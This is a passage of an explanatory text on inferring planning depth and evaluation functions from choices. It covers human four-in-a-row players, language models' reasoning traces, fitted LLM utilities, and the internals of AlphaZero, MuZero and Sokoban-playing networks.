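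To find out whether better players search more deeply, an observer needs a model that lets search, evaluation and oversights vary separately. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues built one for a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can work it out completely, but a computer can simulate a player's choice thousands of times.

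The evaluation function counts patterns. From Black's point of view, the score of position $s$ is

$$V(s)=w_0\,m(s)+\sum_i w_i\big[c_B\,n_i(s,B)-c_W\,n_i(s,W)\big]+\varepsilon$$

Here $m(s)$ measures how much closer Black's pieces are to the centre than White's, and $n_i$ counts one player's patterns of type $i$. The four types are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The factors $c_B$ and $c_W$ rescale the patterns of whoever is about to move, because three in a row is worth much more to a player who can complete it at once. The term $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

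The model chooses a move as follows:

1. Before searching, it drops each pattern on the board with a fixed probability and ignores the dropped patterns throughout the search. This represents a lapse of attention.
2. It scores the position after each legal move and discards moves that score too far below the best one, which is called pruning.
3. It goes to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the possible next moves there in the same way, and passes the results back by minimax.
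4. It repeats the third step, with a fixed probability of stopping after each round, and then plays the move with the highest score.

The procedure is called best-first search because each round extends the most promising line. For example, Black might have two candidate moves that score 2.3 and 1.8. The search extends the first and finds a reply for White that lowers its score to 0.3. The second candidate now looks better, so the next round extends it. The search therefore explores some lines more deeply than others, unlike the fixed-depth searches in the earlier examples. The model also occasionally plays a completely random move.

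Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted ten numbers to each player, including the five weights, the probability of dropping a pattern and the probability of stopping. They fixed the size of the noise instead of fitting it. Doubling the noise, the weights and the pruning threshold together would leave the choices unchanged, so no record of moves could reveal the size of the noise. The weights therefore measure how much a pattern matters relative to the noise in that player's judgement, much as $\beta$ and the scores could not be separated for a Boltzmann-rational agent.

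As with Loftin and Roberts's hidden searches, nobody can calculate the probability of a move exactly, so van Opheusden and colleagues estimated it by simulation. The computer runs the model on a recorded position until the model happens to choose the player's move. If this takes $K$ attempts, then

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac1k$$

is an estimate of the logarithm of the move's probability that is correct on average. Fitting one model to one player this way took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

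### How well the model predicts moves

Forty people played one another without a time limit, making about 137 moves each on average. The fitted model predicted the exact square for 40.8% of the moves that van Opheusden and colleagues had held back from the fit, far better than guessing among the empty squares. In a separate test, 30 people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and tried to tell human games from games the model had played against itself. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

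Van Opheusden and colleagues also fitted 22 alternative models. Some removed a component of the main model, such as pruning or one of the patterns, while others added a component or replaced one, for instance by using a fixed-depth search. The researchers concluded that a model predicts people's choices well only if it has a pattern-based evaluation function, a tree search and some way of overlooking things. They chose the main model as "a parsimonious representative of that model class", so the comparison supports these three ingredients more strongly than it supports best-first search.

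One objection to the evidence for search is that a one-step planner with the right scores can imitate a deeper one. The alternative model without search used only the same few patterns, so its scores couldn't capture the results of a deep search. A model with more patterns might do so, but van Opheusden and colleagues show positions where this is hard to believe. In one of them, the move that looks best without search loses, and the better move holds the draw only through a particular forced sequence of ten moves. A pattern would have to contain that whole sequence to identify such a position without search.

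Oversights mattered most for explaining why people sometimes failed to complete four in a row or to block an opponent who was about to. A model that never drops a pattern has to account for these misses in another way, such as by giving winning patterns too little weight. The chess fit may have undervalued the queen in the same way.

### Ratings, response times and eye movements

All of this evidence comes from moves, but van Opheusden and colleagues then used the numbers fitted to each player's moves to predict other things about that player.

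| What they predicted | People | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two given moves the player would choose | 40 | 58.6% correct, against 50% by guessing |
| How the player would rate the chances of winning from a position, on a seven-point scale | 40 | Correlation of 0.377 |
| How long the player would take over each move | 40 | Correlation of 0.351 |
| How the player's gaze would be spread over the empty squares | 10 | Correlation of 0.535 |

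The ratings are the closest thing to a direct check on the evaluation function, since players judged whole positions without choosing a move. A correlation of 0.377 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in a player's ratings. Van Opheusden and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by selecting equal numbers of won, drawn and lost positions that were hard to judge. Their model also predicted people better than one that always gives the objectively correct answer, so it had captured something about how these players judged, including their mistakes.

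Even so, a rating may not reveal the player's evaluation function, because the player can look a few moves ahead before answering. In the L and R example, an agent that did this would rate the two states at 9 and 7, while its evaluation function scored them at 2 and 5. To measure the evaluation function itself, an experimenter would have to stop people from looking ahead, perhaps by showing each position very briefly.

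Predicting a player's choice between two given moves tests the search and the evaluation function together. This test shows that the fitted numbers carry over to a new task, but a correct prediction could come from either part of the model or from errors in the two that cancel out.

Response times give more information about the search. Van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that ends the model's search once further rounds are unlikely to change the decision, and used the resulting search tree to predict how long the player would think. People took longer where the model searched more. That would be surprising if they looked up their moves from memory, as Shannon's dictionary machine does. But many kinds of deliberation take longer when the options are close, so the correlation doesn't show that people were searching a tree.

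Eye movements give more detail, because the model predicts where a player should look and for how long. People tended to look at the squares that the model's search visited. Players' eyes could simply go to good squares, which would explain part of this without search. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore checked the squares on the model's best line separately for each number of moves ahead. The relation between these squares and where players looked was strongest for the next move but remained detectable up to seven moves ahead.

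They also looked at positions where a player had missed a chance to complete or block four in a row. In most of the examples they show, the player had never looked at the crucial square. The chess study lacked this kind of evidence. Eye movements could show whether a player who lost a queen had looked at the piece attacking it, which would help distinguish an oversight from placing a low value on queens. However, people can notice a square without looking straight at it, and can look at one without understanding the threat.

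### Changing the search by changing the clock

Experimenters can also test a fitted model by trying to change the player's search. Van Opheusden and colleagues asked 30 people to play with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. If the model separates search from evaluation correctly, more time should increase the fitted planning depth and leave the fitted evaluation function unchanged.

The fitted depth increased by about 0.04 moves for each extra second, or 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest time limits. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of the evaluation function, which they measured by how closely its scores matched the outcomes of positions under perfect play. This measure would miss any change in the weights that made some scores better and others worse, so it doesn't quite show that the evaluation function stayed the same.

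Two other results are harder to explain. Players with more time didn't play any better, and the fitted rate of dropped patterns rose by about four percentage points between 5 and 20 seconds. In the model, the extra oversights cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. People may really become less attentive when they have longer to think. But the higher rate might instead reflect some other effect of time that the model leaves out, and the fit would look the same.

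In a longer experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these points to fewer oversights and 36 to deeper search, and find that the evaluation functions got slightly worse. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so the greater depth didn't come from taking more time. These results fit well with the chess tournament, where changing the evaluation function made little difference.

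Players of a mobile version of the game also searched more deeply and overlooked less as they gained experience. In a sample of 1,000 players, however, the evaluation functions improved too. These players had started with worse functions than the people in the laboratory, so they had more to learn.

### How far the fitted depth can be trusted

Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that all these estimates depend on a model that "may not match human planning algorithms". They are particularly concerned about patterns that people recognise but the model lacks. Players might give such a pattern more weight as they gain experience, and this could show up in the fit as deeper search. The coin collector described earlier would lead to the opposite error, in which an observer whose model has an extra feature mistakes search for a preference.

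They reply that the fit does not confuse planning depth with the weights of the patterns the model contains. To test this, they removed one part of the model at a time and checked whether the other fitted numbers shifted to compensate. They also fitted the alternative models to the same players, and stronger players had a greater planning depth in every model where depth could vary. They accept that nobody can rule out missing patterns, but say they have no evidence that adding more would change the result.

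The agreement between models is reassuring about the details in which they differ, such as the pruning rule or the way oversights work, but less so about what they share. Nearly all use the same small set of patterns, so a pattern missing from the main model is usually missing from the alternatives too.

The most direct test would be to fit the model to simulated players with known weights and depths. Van Opheusden and colleagues write that fitting took too much computation to do this. Instead, they fitted the same data twice and compared the same players across sessions. This shows that the estimates are repeatable, but a biased method can make the same error each time.

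The size of the fitted depth is also open to doubt. The model matches people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players say they look ahead and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues say this figure may be misleading because noise builds up along each line, so the model plans the first few moves in detail and the later ones only loosely. They add that the model stops at random and often keeps searching after its decision has settled.

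That extra search cannot be detected from a player's moves. If two players settle on the same move after three rounds, and one plays it immediately while the other keeps checking for ten more rounds, their recorded moves are identical. When van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the fitted depth fell. How far it falls depends on how unlikely a change must be before the search stops, and they report that this threshold cannot be identified from choice data. Stronger players still searched more deeply than weaker ones across a range of thresholds.

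Comparisons of how far ahead players plan are therefore more reliable than estimates of the exact number of moves. An observer can reasonably say that experienced players plan further ahead than beginners, but should hesitate to say that a particular player plans five moves ahead.

The same caution applies to the evaluation function, for which there is less independent evidence. Response times, eye movements and time limits mainly provide evidence about the search. Only the ratings come close to testing the scores, and the correlation was modest. The fitted weights plausibly describe which patterns players care about, but the evidence for the weights' exact sizes is much weaker.

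### Other ways that people might plan

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes planning as "an internal and inherently unobservable process" that researchers study mainly by fitting models to choices. Tree search is the dominant kind of model. The four-in-a-row model is one of the review's main examples, and researchers have since had language models play the same game.

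The cognitive model was missing mechanisms, as van Opheusden and colleagues had worried, although not necessarily patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe training a neural network to predict people's moves and looking for positions where it predicts them better than the cognitive model does. The network doesn't explain the moves, but these positions show where the cognitive model is incomplete. In four-in-a-row, this led researchers to add a bias in how people open the game and to adjust how the model handles the endgame.

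Simpler tasks can leave even the general type of planner in doubt. In the widely used two-step task, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, and then makes a second choice that may earn money. Suppose the first choice leads to the unusual stage and the person wins there. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, whereas someone who plans with a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning stage more often.

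The original study found a mixture of the two patterns and concluded that people use both methods. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that later work has challenged this conclusion. A more sophisticated form of learning from past rewards can produce the choices that look like planning, and someone who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can produce the choices that look like repetition. The same behaviour could therefore come from a person who does no forward search or from one who searches with false beliefs about the task.

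Some alternatives to tree search also change what a fitted evaluation function would mean. An agent using a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each later state from the present one, and values its options by combining these expectations with the current rewards. It doesn't have to imagine the steps in between.

In the L and R example, such an agent could have learned that L usually leads to the state worth 9. If the 9 became a 1 and the agent knew this, it would switch to R at once. But if a new rule blocked the way to that state, the agent would keep choosing L until it had updated its expectations. The one-step fitted function, which was wrong about the searching agent, would be right about this one, at least for a while, because this agent would work out the 9 and the 7 directly from what it had stored.

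People may also combine methods, as in the "plan-until-habit" scheme that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe. In this scheme, a person searches a few steps ahead and then scores the states at the edge of the search by habit, using values learned from experience. A chess program with an evaluation function has the same structure. The person's scores would be their own in the strongest sense, but they would summarise past outcomes and need not reflect any view about which features of a position are good.

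How much people search probably depends on how well they know the game. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge unfamiliar board games, including how fair or fun they would be. A model that simulates parts of a few games, with almost no lookahead at each move, accounted for these judgements. In 2026, Collins and colleagues argued in *Nature* that novices rely on such "flat" simulation, which involves no deep search at each move.

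This doesn't contradict the depth of 4 to 6 in four-in-a-row, because judging a game before playing it is a different task from choosing a move after an hour of play. But it would be a mistake to assume that newcomers use the four-in-a-row planner and infer their evaluation functions on that basis. A person who judges a position by imagining how the rest of the game might go is doing something close to Abramson and Korf's sampling of random games, and may have no stored weights for patterns. An observer could still fit such weights, and they would describe which positions tend to turn out well in the games that person imagines.

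For chess, the planner remains unknown. Kuperwajs and colleagues point to progress with very large collections of online games, including evidence that players think longer in positions where calculation helps more, and that stronger players do this more. But they write that "there is still no process-level theory of human planning in chess", that is, no theory of the steps by which players arrive at their moves. Without one, someone who repeated the 2010 study with millions of games would get a more precise fitted value for the queen, but would still not know whether the players undervalued it or failed to see that they were about to lose it.

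## Language models whose written search can be compared with their choices

Researchers cannot watch a chess player search, so they infer the search from moves, response times and eye movements. Many language models, however, write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it often includes candidate moves and expected replies. An observer who could read the search from the trace would only have to fit the evaluation function. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and colleagues tried this with four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. They found that the models mostly did not choose their moves by the search they had written.

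### From reasoning traces to search trees

Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. On each turn, the model received the rules and the current position as text and answered with the coordinates of a square. Four-in-a-row is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

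For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, users can see only a summary of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces in 1,092 games. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, counts twice because it played at two levels of reasoning effort.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. If a model considered playing at (2,4), expected a reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and also mentioned (0,3) without following it up, the tree has two candidate moves, and the first has two replies below it. Models also mention squares when they describe the board, so picking out every coordinate in the text would overcount the moves they considered. A simple text-matching program found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 moves that the model was considering.

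To check GPT-5's trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75% of them, and most of its errors were small. It found 97% of the candidate moves but only 84% of the moves four levels down. It added wrong moves about as often as it missed real ones, so the trees were not systematically too shallow.

Most of the written search was short. The average maximum depth, counting each side's move separately, ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models, with a mean of 1.78. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the 4 to 6 moves fitted to human players. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models' figure counts moves they wrote down, while the human figure comes from a simulated search that may continue after a person would have stopped.

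Models that wrote larger search trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B won more at high effort than at medium effort. The advantage seemed to come from considering more candidate moves. Among models that considered the same number of moves, those that looked further ahead did not win significantly more games.

### Four ways to use a tree

Chen and colleagues next predicted each move from its tree. They used a pattern-counting evaluation function, here called $h$, that is nearly the same as the one in the human study but without the noise. A single factor $C$ rescales the patterns of whichever player is about to move.

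They kept this form fixed and compared four rules for turning it into a value $V$ for each possible move:

- **No tree.** Ignore the trace and score the position after every legal move with $h$.
- **Myopic.** Score the position after each candidate move in the tree with $h$, and ignore everything below it, so $V(s)=h(s)$.
- **Full tree.** Score the positions where the written lines end with $h$, and pass those scores back by minimax. Every earlier position gets $V(s)=B(s)$, where $B(s)$ is the highest value among the positions that follow $s$ in the tree on the model's turn, and the lowest on the opponent's.
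- **Discount.** Mix the two. Where a line continues beyond $s$,

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,B(s)$$

The discount rule becomes the myopic rule when $\gamma=0$ and the full-tree rule when $\gamma=1$. Under all four rules, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{V}$.

Suppose a model is choosing between two moves, and its evaluation function gives one point for each open pair of the model's pieces. Move A makes three open pairs, but the model predicts a reply that blocks all of them. Move B makes one open pair, and the predicted reply does not block it.

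| Rule | Value of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 against 1 | 88% |
| Discount, with $\gamma=0.44$ | 1.68 against 1 | 66% |
| Full tree | 0 against 1 | 27% |

### The models' moves fitted the myopic rule

Thirteen of the 14 models had enough usable turns for a fit, and the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone was right 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to the data, the weight on deeper positions fell to near zero for most models. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search predicted people's moves better than a one-step rule.

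An observer who took the written search to be the planner would therefore have fitted the evaluation function under the wrong backup rule. In the example, suppose the language model follows the myopic rule and picks A 88% of the time. According to the written lines, A leads to a position with no open pairs and B to a position with one. The full-tree rule can match the 88% only if each pair is worth −2 points, so the observer would conclude that the model avoids open pairs, when it values them. Reading the trace more carefully would not help, because the model wrote down the reply that blocks the pairs but didn't act on it.

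The observer has a chance of noticing the error here because the same few weights must fit thousands of positions, so a weight of −2 would soon make bad predictions elsewhere. If the fitted function could give every position its own score, the observer would learn much less from comparing the two rules.

The written search still carried information, since the myopic rule beat the no-tree rule for all 13 models. This was partly because the myopic rule chose only among the moves in the trace, not all legal moves, which helped most with models that considered few candidates. Chen and colleagues infer that for such models the decisive step is choosing which moves to consider. The fitted evaluation function leaves that step out. If a model writes down two of 30 moves, the weights describe how it picks between those two, but not why it passed over the other 28.

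Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out lines of play many moves deep and then ignore them. Its network may be unable to pass values back through a tree spread over thousands of words. It may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. Or it may lose track of the board as it imagines more moves, in which case ignoring distant positions is sensible. If the last explanation is right, the same model could plan further ahead in a game whose positions are easier to track, and an observer should not assume that it plans only one step ahead there.

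### Checks on the comparison

A simpler rule can win a comparison because the fitting procedure is biased towards it. Chen and colleagues tested for this with simulated players, a check that van Opheusden and colleagues had found too demanding. They generated artificial moves from each fitted rule, using the real trees, and then fitted both rules to those moves. For 12 of the 13 models, whichever rule had generated the moves fitted them better. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the least data (211 turns). The procedure can therefore tell the myopic and full-tree rules apart if one of them is true, but the check did not test whether the models follow some third rule.

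Patterns taken from research on people might also suit shallow search better than deep search, so Chen and colleagues repeated the fits with a more neutral set of 14 features, which count how many lines of four squares contain each possible mix of the two players' pieces. The myopic rule again fitted better for every model. The fitted $\gamma$ was zero for ten of the 13 models, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort.

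They describe these three values as giving little weight to deeper positions, which seems too strong for 0.44. In the example above, that value lowers the probability of A from 88% to 66%, so at least one model may have made real use of the replies it wrote down.

The full-tree rule may also have been at a disadvantage. If a model writes a reply to one candidate move but not to another, the rule scores the first after the opponent has improved its position and the second before the opponent has moved. If the model examines its favourite move most closely, the rule would then score that move too low. The factor $C$ may correct some of this, but probably not all. A model could therefore look myopic in the comparison even if it uses the replies it writes in some way other than minimax.

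### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The first level of the tree can predict a model's moves well even if the model did not rely on that level. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the traces of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, to see whether its moves changed. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it belonged to and the moves simulated in it. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace as if the trace were its own reasoning, and made the model answer immediately.

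The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise have repeated it. Deleting only those changed the move 2.1% of the time. They also deleted the branch for a particular candidate move, meaning all the paragraphs about that move and what might follow it, and then put some of the paragraphs back.

| What they deleted from the branch | Moves changed, chosen move's branch | Moves changed, largest other branch |
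|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| Everything except paragraphs that simulate only the model's own next move | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's reply | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The written reasoning affects the choice, because deleting the chosen branch had a much larger effect than deleting another one. Restoring the shallow paragraphs removed almost all of that effect, and the opponent's replies added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decision depends only on the shallowest evaluation of each move.

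Even with the whole branch removed, the model made the same move 68% of the time. The rest of the trace, including any scan for threats at the beginning, was still there and may have been enough for the model to find the move. The model may also have been able to find it without any written reasoning.

### What a one-step fit could still hide

A one-step planner can imitate a deeper one if its evaluation function already contains the results of the deeper search. So the myopic planner could fit well because the language models look ahead and then choose by the backed-up values. The simple features and the deletions are both evidence against this, but neither rules it out. The limits described here are inferences from the design of the experiments, not findings by Chen and colleagues.

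The main evaluation function has only five weights and the factor $C$, so it cannot represent the outcome of a long forced sequence, which depends on exactly where the pieces stand. If such sequences often decided the models' moves, the function should have had trouble predicting those moves. However, it could beat three other rules without predicting every move well.

A one-step rule can imitate a short search. After the model moves, it is the opponent's turn, so $C$ multiplies the opponent's patterns. An opponent with three in a row and room for a fourth wins on the next move. A large enough weight on that pattern makes the one-step rule avoid such positions, just as a search that included the opponent's reply would. The rule therefore fits a model that checks for an immediate loss as well as it fits one that has only learned to avoid the pattern. The same is true with the 14 neutral features,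 one of which counts lines with three opposing pieces and an empty square.

The deletions provide some separate evidence because they don't depend on any evaluation function. But the researchers restore paragraphs according to the moves each one simulates, regardless of how the model reached its conclusions. A model might follow a line for five moves and then write that (2,4) looks strong. If the label for that last paragraph lists only (2,4), the paragraph is restored with the shallow ones. It still carries the result of the deeper search, like a backed-up value, so deleting the line that led to it no longer matters. A restored paragraph also repeats the name of the chosen move, which might be enough to make the model choose it again.

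A better test would change the outcome of a deep line and delete everything the model wrote after it. For example, the researchers could insert a winning reply for the opponent and let the model continue reasoning from there. If the model still judged the first move the same way, the case for myopia would be much stronger.

These results do not cover lookahead that a model does inside its network without writing it down. They show fairly well that these models did not choose by applying minimax to the lines they wrote. They are weaker evidence that the models did no useful lookahead at all, and so that lookahead did not affect the fitted weights. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of what they write.

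### Utilities fitted to choices between outcomes

Researchers also fit functions to language models' choices when there is no game to search. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" as an answer. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the model picks whichever is higher at the time:

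$$\Pr(\text{picks }x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two outcomes with the same mean each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Larger models fitted this rule better, and the largest preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in under 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The consistency shows that one ranking summarises a model's answers to such questions, but not that the ranking guides its other behaviour.

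Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that further step. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In the same kind of comparison, urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models could have done better work.

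In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) also allowed for limited planning. Preferences measured with standard questions still did not consistently predict play in three social dilemmas, although models fitted to one dilemma predicted play in the others with some success.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and still found stable preferences, which is also evidence that the choices are not merely verbal. The preferences were stronger in more capable models. But a model can reliably choose one task over another without working harder for a reward it ranks highly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the preferences may belong to the persona a model adopts and not to the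 model itself.

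## Looking inside trained networks and brains

A researcher who can read a network's weights and activations doesn't have to infer its evaluation function from its choices. Some programs have one built in. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, contains a network that scores positions, and its search procedure is public. A researcher can therefore work out what evaluation function an observer would fit to AlphaZero's moves and compare it with the one the program computes.

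### AlphaZero's prior over moves

AlphaZero's network produces two outputs for each position. One is a value, which estimates how good the position is. The other is a prior, which gives each legal move a probability before any search. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree of possible continuations, and at every position it takes the move with the highest

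$$Q(a)+c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value the search has found so far for move $a$, $\pi_0(a)$ is the prior, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$, $N$ is the total number of tries and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the search passes this score back along the path.

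After the last simulation, AlphaZero doesn't compare the values $Q$ directly. It picks each move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what these counts amount to. The share of tries that each move gets stays close to the policy that maximises the average $Q$ minus a penalty for departing from the prior. That policy is

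$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_0(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of moves and $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) offers an intuitive reading: under this policy, every move has the same search score once the bonus is included. The search always tries the move with the highest score, and each try shrinks that move's bonus, so the scores level out.

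### How the prior gets into the fitted values

Suppose an observer sees only AlphaZero's moves and assumes that it is Boltzmann-rational over the values of moves. The observer fits a score $g$ to each move. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two moves' probabilities gives

$$\beta\,[g(a)-g(b)]=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\log\frac{\alpha-Q(b)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

The first term is the prior, and the second depends on the values that the search found. The observer's model has no separate term for the prior, so the prior ends up in the fitted scores. If the search finds two moves equally good, the second term is zero and the whole fitted difference comes from the prior. Grill and colleagues also give the policy, proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, that results from measuring the penalty in the other direction. An observer of an agent with this policy would fit $\log\pi_0(a)+Q(a)/\lambda$,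 up to a constant and the factor $\beta$.

The prior can even reverse the order of two moves. Suppose the search values move A at 0.5 and move B at 0.6, but the prior gives A 80% and B 20%. With $c=1.25$ and $\beta=1$, the formula gives:

| Simulations | $\lambda$ | How often the agent plays A | Fitted score of A minus B | Search value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 67% | +0.71 | −0.1 |
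| 800 | 0.044 | 31% | −0.79 | −0.1 |

With 50 simulations, the observer concludes that the agent rates A above B, although its search assigns B the higher value. With 800, the penalty for departing from the prior is weaker, and the fitted order is correct. The agent's values are the same in both rows, but to an observer who compared them, the agent would seem to have changed its mind.

These percentages are for the exact formula, and the actual counts differ slightly. Grill and colleagues show that if the search values stay fixed, the difference is at most $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)$, or about two percentage points for two moves and 50 simulations.

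An observer who knew the prior and the search settings could correct the mistake, since $Q(a)=\alpha-\lambda\,\pi_0(a)/\bar\pi(a)$. But the observer can't work out the prior from moves alone, because a prior equal to the agent's policy, combined with equal values for every move, fits any record of play in which every move has nonzero probability. Watching the same agent with different numbers of simulations would help to separate the prior from the values, as long as the extra search didn't also change $Q$.

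In practice the prior and the values often agree, because training adjusts the prior to match the results of earlier searches. The prior is a habit learned from past evaluations, much like the learned values used where the search stops in the "plan-until-habit" scheme for people. An observer who includes the prior in the fitted scores counts those past evaluations along with present ones. Even $Q$ is an output of the search, like the 9 and the 7 in the L and R example.

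### MuZero's errors about unfamiliar moves

AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, while its successor MuZero has to learn a model of what its actions lead to. Training requires this model to predict only the rewards, values and move probabilities that the search needs, not the next position or screen image.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a model predicts rewards. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For each state in a sample, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the real total for every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task. The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor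 at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then removed the prior, so that the search treated all actions alike at first, and estimated the value of each end state by random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than with the real rules, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The prior steers the search towards actions whose consequences the model predicts well.

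This can mislead an observer whose assumed planner uses the real rules. If MuZero avoids a good line of play because its model underestimates the reward, the observer will conclude that MuZero doesn't value the reward. Skalse and Abate's result about wrong transition probabilities applies here, even though MuZero isn't one of the unusual agents that their examples needed.

Reading an agent's reward predictions directly has a different weakness. A researcher can feed MuZero's model any sequence of actions and get a predicted reward, which is certainly the agent's own. But predictions for unfamiliar sequences are often wrong, and they seldom affect what the agent does because the prior keeps the search away from those sequences.

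### A network that learned to plan

AlphaZero and MuZero plan because their designers wrote a search procedure for them. A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban has learned to plan without a search procedure written for it. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid and must get each one onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

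The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps a memory laid out like the board and updates it three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the rules or search procedure, and it learned from rewards alone. Even so, it solves more levels if it has to stand still and compute for a few steps before it starts.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these networks using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from where. The probes did far better than similar probes given only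 the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

The probes' predictions, drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the routes in its memory predicted its later actions better.

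To check that the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and changed the network's activations. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of the same size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is stronger evidence than deleting parts of a written trace, because the researchers put a specific new plan into the network and the agent carried it out.

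### How the network stores, extends and drops a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of another DRC network to find out how it makes these plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high number on a square in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from it later.

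When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To rule out the larger number of path channels as the reason for the gap, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan in four stages:

1. It marks a few first moves next to each box and target.
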